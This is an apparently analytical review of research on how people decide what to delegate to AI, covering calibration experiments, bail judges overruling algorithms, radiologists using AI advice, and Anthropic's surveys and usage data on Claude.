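Training of this kind teaches people only their overall accuracy. This is enough in the circle task, where all circles are equally good candidates for a reminder. With photographs, it would help people who think they are right 85 percent of the time but are right only 70 percent of the time. They would learn to delegate more, though not which photographs to delegate.

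### Showing people how the AI works

The experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know* used explanations of the AI to change how people saw themselves. In the first experiment, the 149 estate agents decided which apartments to price themselves and which to leave to an AI that used the same eight features, such as living space and year of construction. One group also saw graphs of how the AI's price generally changed with each feature. Agents received no explanations for individual apartments, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was.

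| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' confidence in their own prices | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Agents' prices within 10% of the listing | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Overconfidence, in points | 43.3 | 29.3 |
| Apartments delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Average error on apartments kept | €478,000 | €290,000 |
| AI's average error on apartments delegated | €130,000 | €92,000 |
| Average error overall | €335,000 | €184,000 |

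Overconfidence fell because the agents became less confident. Their accuracy rose only slightly, and the rise could easily be due to chance. They delegated more, and the overall error fell by 45 percent.

Some of that improvement came from giving more work to a much better AI. If agents had delegated 54 percent of the apartments but the average errors on kept and delegated apartments had stayed the same, the overall error would have fallen only to about €290,000. The rest came from smaller errors within each category, mainly on the apartments that agents kept. The researchers conclude that agents had become better at recognising which apartments they would misprice.

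Agents might instead have learned pricing skills from the graphs. To check this, the researchers had each agent make one of the four decisions before seeing anything about the apartment. Better pricing skills would have reduced errors on these apartments too, but the explanations made no difference to those errors.

The same check suggests that agents without explanations were bad at choosing which apartments to keep. Their errors were about €139,000 larger on apartments they kept after seeing the details than on apartments they kept blind. Agents with explanations made errors about €35,000 smaller on apartments they kept after seeing the details than on those they kept blind. So the explanations may mostly have stopped agents from keeping the wrong apartments, without making them very good at choosing. These differences are uncertain because there were few blind decisions and a few expensive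 apartments can dominate an average error in euros.

Even with explanations, agents did worse than if they had delegated everything to the AI, whose average error was €114,000. A perfect division of tasks between agents and the AI would have reduced the error only to €92,000. The experiment was therefore a fairly easy test, since almost anything that led agents to delegate more would have helped.

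It is also unclear how much of the effect came from self-knowledge. The researchers estimate that better calibration accounts for 23 percent of the increase in delegation. Greater trust in the AI, which rose by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, accounts for an estimated 31 percent. This fits Lee and Moray's view that trust matters too. Trust did not account for the smaller errors, but calibration accounted for an estimated 38 percent of the improvement on apartments that agents kept. These estimates rest on statistical assumptions because the researchers varied the explanations, not confidence or trust directly.

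### Loans that people usually misjudge

The second experiment in *Knowing (Not) to Know* is more relevant to hard items. The researchers recruited 200 people who worked in finance and insurance and analysed the 152 who passed attention checks. For each of 30 loans, participants chose either to predict whether the borrower had repaid or to delegate the prediction, and they rated their confidence. They saw the loan's details before choosing in 25 of the 30 cases. They knew that half the borrowers had defaulted.

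Explanations again reduced overconfidence, from 11.8 to 4.2 points. Delegation rose from 53.5 to 59.1 percent and accuracy from 63.2 to 66.0 percent. The extra delegation cannot explain all of this gain, because that would require the AI to be 50 points more accurate than people on the additional loans. People probably also changed which loans they delegated, although the accuracy gain is only just statistically significant and some of it may be due to chance.

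Before the experiment, other people had predicted the outcomes of the same loans without AI, so the researchers could sort the loans by difficulty. They counted a loan as easier if at least 70 percent of these people predicted it correctly, the same threshold as in the image experiments.

| Loans | People right without AI | Confidence without explanation | Confidence with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
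| Easier (30% of loans) | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |
| Harder (70% of loans) | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |

Without explanations, people were almost as confident about the harder loans as about the easier ones. Explanations lowered their confidence in both, but by nearly twice as much for the harder loans. This improved resolution only slightly. The gap in confidence between easier and harder loans grew from 2.3 to 5.2 points, while the gap in accuracy was 34 points. People also became more underconfident about the easier loans.

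Explanations significantly increased both delegation and accuracy on the harder loans, but had no significant effect on either for the easier loans. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because there were more than twice as many harder loans, which made an effect on them easier to detect.

People got fewer than half of the harder loans right, which is worse than chance, so some of these loans must have been misleading and not just puzzling. People don't doubt their judgment of such loans, but an explanation might lead them to. For example, a loan officer who has never considered a loan's length may see that the AI gives it a lot of weight and begin to question her own judgment of long loans.

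The data fit this idea. People rated how similar the AI's approach was to their own on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who answered 6 or 7 changed their confidence very little. The others became less confident, and their confidence fell significantly more on the harder loans. But people gave these ratings themselves, after seeing the explanations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. To rule this out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to an AI that reasons as they do or one that does not.

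Explanations could also do harm this way. If an AI has learned a false pattern, a person who notices the disagreement may doubt a correct judgment. The researchers acknowledge this risk but did not observe it, because delegating more improved results in both of their experiments.

The loan experiment does not show whether explanations would change the flat line for hard photographs, because the researchers compared the harder loans only with the easier ones, not with one another. They could use the same data to test whether explanations lower confidence most on the loans that the fewest people get right.

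### Information about the task and about the AI

Spitzer and colleagues gave people information that might help them judge their own chances of being right, the AI's chances, or both. The 240 participants used an American's age, education, occupation and working hours to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. One group could see how each feature related to income. A second group could see how accurate the AI was for different values of each feature, a third could see both, and a fourth neither. Each participant decided on 12 cases drawn at random from 60.

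| Information | Joint accuracy, compared with none | Cases delegated out of 12, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| About the data | +1.7 points | −0.9 |
| About the AI | +2.5 points | +1.0 |
| Both | +7.2 points | +0.7 |

Only the group with both kinds of information was significantly more accurate than the group with none. It did not delegate significantly more, so Spitzer and colleagues conclude that its members were better at choosing which cases to delegate. This fits the delegation rule, which requires an estimate of both.

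However, learning how education and working hours relate to income may also make people better at judging incomes, so the 7-point gain (less than one case in 12) could come partly from better answers on the cases they kept. Spitzer and colleagues had everyone answer all 12 cases, including those they had delegated, so their data could separate this effect from that of better delegation.

The paper by Spitzer and Holstein gives a second reason for caution. It appears to analyse the same 240 people, since their number, ages, sexes and completion times match exactly. In its statistical model, which allows for differences between people and between cases, the advantage of having both kinds of information is no longer significant (0.27 on a log-odds scale, standard error 0.19). Some of the original gain may therefore reflect which cases people happened to get.

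In the same analysis, people tended to delegate a case when they felt less suited to it than to the task in general. This tendency was stronger by about half among those who had only information about the data, and by about a third among those who had only information about the AI. The information seems to have made people act more on their feelings about a case, but those feelings did not become a better guide to whether the final answer would be right.

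People with a high opinion of AI in general tended to rate it highly on each case, but this link was much weaker among people who had both kinds of information than in the other groups. Those with both may have been judging the AI case by case, which would help with items that are hard for the person and even harder for the AI.

Other attempts to inform people have had mixed or unclear results. Spitzer and colleagues report that Taudien and colleagues improved joint performance by telling people how accurate the AI was and how certain it was about each item. Pinski and colleagues (2023) taught people about AI in general, including its strengths and weaknesses compared with people's. Spitzer and colleagues cite that study in one place as evidence that such teaching improves performance and in another as evidence that it does not, so it is unclear from their account whether the teaching worked.

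Spitzer and colleagues do not analyse easier and harder cases separately, and feedback did not improve people's judgment of hard photographs. Of these attempts to improve delegation, only the explanations in the loan experiment led to a measured gain on items that people usually get wrong.

### Letting the AI choose

Inversion does not depend on people's self-knowledge. But Fügener and colleagues only simulated it, and their AI did not account for how hard each photograph was for people.

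Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, built an AI that classifies images and predicts when people will classify them correctly. It passes an image to a person when it rates the person as more likely to be right than itself. The researchers trained it on distorted pictures of 16 kinds of object and the labels people had given them, then asked 196 new participants to classify 20 images each.

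| Who answered | Images | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People who knew the AI had chosen their images | Chosen by the AI | 84.5% |
| People who did not know | Chosen by the AI | 83.7% |
| AI | Chosen by the AI for people | 60% |
| People | Random | 67.1% |
| AI | All test images | 75.8% |
| People and AI together | All test images | 80.0% |

People and the AI working together were about 4 points more accurate than the AI alone. The earlier simulation left open whether people would behave differently if they knew that an AI was assigning their work. In this experiment, people were about as accurate whether or not they knew.

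Hemmer and colleagues also conclude that delegation by the AI improves people's performance by making them more confident in their ability. Their design cannot show this, because the people who scored 67.1 percent saw random images, while the others saw images that the AI expected people to get right. Easier images would raise both accuracy and confidence even if confidence had no effect on accuracy. They could also explain why people who received the chosen images were more satisfied with the task. A fairer comparison would give people the same chosen images before and after raising their confidence.

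The published averages imply that the AI delegated only about 17 percent of the images to people. It was right on about 79 percent of those it kept, while people would have been right on roughly 64 percent of them. So it was reasonable for the AI to keep most of the images.

This method helps with items that are hard for people but not for the AI, because the AI handles them itself and people don't have to recognise that they might be wrong. But the AI learned what people can do from one label per image, taken from a pool of 145 workers, so it estimates how hard an image is for people in general. To account for one person's expertise, such as a breeder's knowledge of malamutes, it would need a record of that person's own answers.

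An AI that delegates also has to identify the items it is likely to get wrong. In the earlier simulation, the AI was almost always right on the photographs it kept. Hemmer and colleagues' AI was wrong on about a fifth of the distorted images it kept, and these mistakes made up about 17 of the 20 errors that remained in every 100 images. Like the people who could delegate to an AI, it kept many items that it then got wrong.

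## Surveys and observation of people at work

People at work decide which tasks to bring to an AI, and they care about saving time and avoiding blame as well as being right. Workplace data can show which tasks they hand over and the reasons they give, but rarely what they would have answered without the AI.

Some of the best field evidence comes from professionals who can overrule an algorithm's recommendation. Their decisions test how well they step in when they know better than the algorithm, a skill related to delegation but distinct from it.

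### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that came before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended either release or detention until trial. Judges overruled it in 18 percent of cases, rejecting about 12 percent of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain.

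Finding out who was right is harder, because when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns what that person would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and some judges released more defendants than others, so the researchers could use the lenient judges' cases to estimate how the defendants detained by stricter judges would have behaved. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so no judge looked worse just for being strict or lenient.

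On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had overruled it at random. These shares depend on the estimates for detained defendants. Several other ways of making the estimates gave similar results, but without the random assignment, the data would be compatible with anything from 0 to 98 percent of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

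Judges who beat the algorithm overruled it about as often as other judges did, at similar levels of risk and for similar-looking defendants. It is therefore hard to tell from override rates whether judges overrule the algorithm in the right cases, or from delegation rates whether people delegate the right photographs.

The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm ignored. The weaker judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. But 10 percent of 62 judges is only about six people, so *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats these differences as suggestive.

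The study didn't record judges' confidence, so it can't show whether they were most confident when they overruled the algorithm. Judges also had little chance to learn from their mistakes, since a judge who detains a defendant never finds out whether detention was necessary.

We also can't tell how often judges deferred to the algorithm, because a judge who follows a recommendation may have reached the same view alone. But the release rate drops by nearly 14 percentage points at the cutoff between the two recommendations, so the recommendation seems to change the decision for about one in seven defendants near the cutoff.

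Research on other professions is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which hiring managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. They also cite a 2022 study in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they knew more.

### Radiologists with and without an AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compares people's decisions with and without advice, which the bail study could not do. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays of past patients, sometimes with an AI's estimate of how likely each finding was and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. Sixty-eight of them assessed the same patients' X-rays both with and without the AI. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the average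 opinion of five chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved their assessments closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The estimates improved accuracy among radiologists who had been unsure and reduced it among those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

This would be expected if the radiologists' confidence was informative and they failed to use it. They would have done better if they had kept their own view when sure and moved further towards the AI when unsure. But part of the contrast might appear even without AI. A radiologist who puts the probability of a finding at 5 percent on one reading will tend to give a slightly higher figure on another, and since most such findings are absent, the second reading will look worse. Sorting the cases by the AI's certainty avoids this problem.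 The AI helped when it was confident that a finding was absent and did harm when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, where 1 would mean taking it at face value. At that weight, evidence that should raise a radiologist's estimate of the likelihood of a finding from 50 to 90 percent raises it only to about 64 percent. Radiologists also treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray, so they could count the same shadow twice.

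Because of these errors, the researchers would give most cases either to the AI alone, when it is confident, or to a radiologist alone. They would give few cases to a radiologist with AI advice. Even if missing a disease were extremely harmful, radiologists would need to see only about half the cases.

Clinical histories, which the AI did not use, made radiologists more accurate. As with the better judges, people had the most to add where they had relevant information that the AI lacked. Feeling sure is a poor substitute for such information, because a person can feel sure from the same image the AI used.

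Self-knowledge also seems to help people use advice. Martin reanalyzed the radiologists' data in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* and found that how much people gained from the AI depended on their ability and the calibration of their beliefs. Agarwal and colleagues cite this analysis as showing that radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more.

People can also defer too much to AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed a cancer. In those 14 cases, radiologists working without the AI had a 32 percent higher detection rate than those who saw its advice.

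### Scrutiny and blame

People may follow an algorithm for reasons that have nothing to do with who is more likely to be right. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. A visible mistake was more damaging to the judges near an election, while their ability to predict misconduct presumably stayed the same.

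Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. One version of the paper suggests that a recommendation reduces a judge's liability for mistakes, while another refers more generally to the cost of certain decisions. Albright argues that an algorithm can change what people do by changing their incentives as well as by informing them.

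Agarwal and colleagues also considered liability. A radiologist who fears being blamed for a missed disease might raise an estimate on the AI's advice but refuse to lower one. The radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, which counts against this explanation. But they were reading old cases in a study, where a missed disease could not harm a patient or lead to a lawsuit, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of liability in a hospital.

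### Why engineers care about checking

Software engineers hand far more varied work to AI than judges or radiologists do. In August 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). They used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent of it. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean that the work needs no checking, and others that it needs only a light check.

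The engineers said they handed tasks to AI because the tasks were easy to check, self-contained, boring or unimportant, among other reasons. Some mentioned tasks that they knew little about but that did not seem very complex. This comes close to the delegation rule, because such tasks are hard for the person and probably easy for the AI. But ease of checking can justify using the AI even when the engineer is very unlikely to make a mistake.

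Suppose a task takes an engineer *T* minutes, prompting the AI and checking its work takes *c* minutes, and the AI succeeds with probability *q*. If the engineer checks everything and redoes whatever fails, the average time is:

*c* + (1 − *q*)*T*

This is less than *T* whenever *c* < *qT*. For a one-hour task and an AI that succeeds half the time, the engineer saves time if prompting and checking take less than 30 minutes. This condition does not depend on how likely the engineer is to make a mistake. If the checks catch every mistake the AI makes, accuracy does not suffer either, because the engineer redoes the work the AI got wrong. If the checks are unreliable, the engineer again has to consider whether they or the AI is more likely to be right.

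The calculation also fits the engineers' habit of doing very short tasks themselves, since explaining a ten-minute job to Claude can take as long as doing it. But work that a person checks before using is closer to advice than to delegation as defined here.

Checking Claude's work requires expertise, which may be why the engineers disagreed about where to use it. Some preferred to use it outside their own field, where they were slower and presumably more likely to make mistakes. Others preferred to use it for familiar work because they could spot Claude's mistakes. One security engineer described a clever but dangerous proposal from Claude that only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem.

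Enjoyment also mattered. One person was less likely to use Claude the more exciting a task was, and on average people said they would not have enjoyed doing 44 percent of their Claude-assisted work themselves. This makes it more plausible that some people in the image experiments kept photographs because they liked labelling them. Employees also estimated that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. They would have given no answer of their own for that work, so there is no human error to compare with the AI's.

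These interviews suggest that ease of checking matters a lot, but they cannot show that it matters more than a person's own likelihood of error, because Anthropic did not rank the reasons or test how well people would have done alone. Its staff are also unusual users, and the models they had, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, are now several generations old.

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports on observations of 13 experienced developers at work and a survey of 99. The developers found AI agents suitable for clearly described, straightforward tasks but less suitable for decisions about a program's overall structure, and they wanted to stay in control.

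### Experts hand over more at a time

Newer data come from observing people use AI instead of asking them about it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Only the user knows what they want to build, so this split doesn't necessarily reflect a judgement about who is more accurate.

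Claude also rated each user's expertise in the task. In a typical novice session, one instruction led Claude to take about five actions, such as editing a file or running a command, compared with about 12 in an expert session. Experts may hand over more work because they can give clearer instructions and check longer stretches of work. One might expect the opposite pattern if people handed over work mainly because they could not do it themselves.

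Sessions ended in success, with firm evidence such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time for novices and 28 to 33 percent of the time for intermediate and more expert users. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and one sign of low expertise was that Claude tended to correct the user, so a session that went badly could make the user look less expert. We also can't tell from the data who benefited more, because we don't know how novices and experts would have done without Claude.

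### Success rates on longer tasks

Usage data can show how an AI's success changes with difficulty. Anthropic's January *Economic Index* report (2026) examined conversations from November 2025 and found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. For requests made through the programming interface that businesses use, The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Claude succeeded on about 60 percent of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45 percent of those that would take more than five hours.

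People may have been right to hand over the long tasks despite the 45 percent success rate, because they might have failed even more often themselves. A long task may also be merely tedious, rather than one that people tend to get wrong. Through the programming interface, a company's software often sends every item of a certain kind to the AI, so no one decides about each item.

Individual users come closer to delegating when they give Claude a task and leave it to finish with little discussion. The share of conversations like this rose from 27 percent in January 2025 to 39 percent in August, then fell to 32 percent in November. Anthropic suggests that new product features may have encouraged people to work more collaboratively.

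How much people delegate seems to depend heavily on the product they use. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), a typical conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of discussion in the ordinary chat and desktop products, but a single instruction in the coding tool. The requests are similar, so a difference in the writers' likelihood of error probably does not explain the gap. However, people may choose the coding tool when they already intend to hand over the whole job.

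People also respond to difficulty by choosing a different AI. Anthropic's March *Economic Index* report (2026) covers a week of use in February 2026. According to The Decoder's article on the report, *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, paying users chose Opus, their most capable option, for 55 percent of coding tasks and 45 percent of educational ones. Longer-term users succeeded about 4 percentage points more often than newer ones after adjustment for task type and other differences. They may have learned which tasks to bring or how to write better instructions, or people who had little success may have stopped using Claude.

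### What people say about difficult problems

Surveys can measure people's beliefs, which usage records don't contain. The June report linked answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their recent sessions. Users who more often gave Claude whole tasks also thought AI could do more of their job. Anthropic cannot tell whether belief in AI leads to delegation, as it does in the laboratory, or whether people who delegate see more of what AI can do.

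People with at least 15 years of work experience estimated that AI could do a smaller share of their tasks than people in their first year did, by about 10 percentage points. Perhaps the more experienced group compared AI with their own greater skill, but senior people also do different work, much of which involves managing others.

One small survey asked directly about difficulty. For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute of technology three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. In the last round, 57 percent said they used AI for simple problems, 74 percent for difficult ones and 48 percent for complex ones.

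AI use therefore seems to rise with difficulty and then fall. People may doubt that the AI can solve complex problems, or that they could check its solution. But the participants described their habits for broad classes of problem, and they might have disagreed about which problems were difficult and which were complex.

The participants also received four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty. For each, they said how hard it seemed and whether they would consult ChatGPT. The shares of correct answers were 95.2, 81.0, 66.7 and 47.8 percent. These percentages match 20, 17 and 14 correct answers out of 21, and 11 out of 23, so a single answer changes a percentage by more than 4 points.

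On the hardest problem, belief that the solution was correct exceeded actual accuracy by 34.6 points. This looks like overconfidence on hard items, but only people who had used ChatGPT rated their solutions, while the accuracy figures seem to include everyone who answered. The ratings also concerned answers produced with AI, as did the confidence ratings that Fernandes and colleagues collected.

### The answer that nobody records

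Nearly all of this evidence leaves out how people would have answered without AI. Suppose two people each give the AI 40 of their 100 items, and it gets 70 percent of those right. Their usage records would look identical, but the first person would have got half of the 40 right alone, and so gains 8 right answers. The second would have got 90 percent right, and so loses 8, unless the time saved lets them make up those answers elsewhere.

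| Evidence | Person's answer without AI | How researchers judge success | Other influences on the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image experiments | Mostly estimated from other people | Known correct labels | Effort, enjoyment |
| Bail judges | Not observed | Misconduct, seen only after release | Elections, blame |
| Radiologists | Observed for 68 people | Opinion of five specialists | No consequences for patients |
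| Anthropic's staff | Not observed | People's own accounts | Ease of checking, boredom, stakes |
| Claude sessions | Not observed | Mostly Claude's reading of transcripts | Product, time, cost |
| Hümmer and colleagues | Not separated from answers with AI | Correct answers to four problems | Ability to check |

Controlled experiments can fill this gap by having people answer before they delegate. Researchers can also hold the AI's accuracy fixed and vary one influence at a time. However, payments of a few cents per correct label poorly reproduce the stakes when a patient's health or a judge's reputation is at risk.

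An employer could combine the two approaches by asking staff to answer a small random sample of real items before deciding whether to delegate them. If staff would make errors on 50 percent of the items they delegate and 30 percent of those they keep, about 90 independent items of each kind would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. However, staff might take less care over some of these answers, as the estate agents may have done when pricing apartments they had already delegated.
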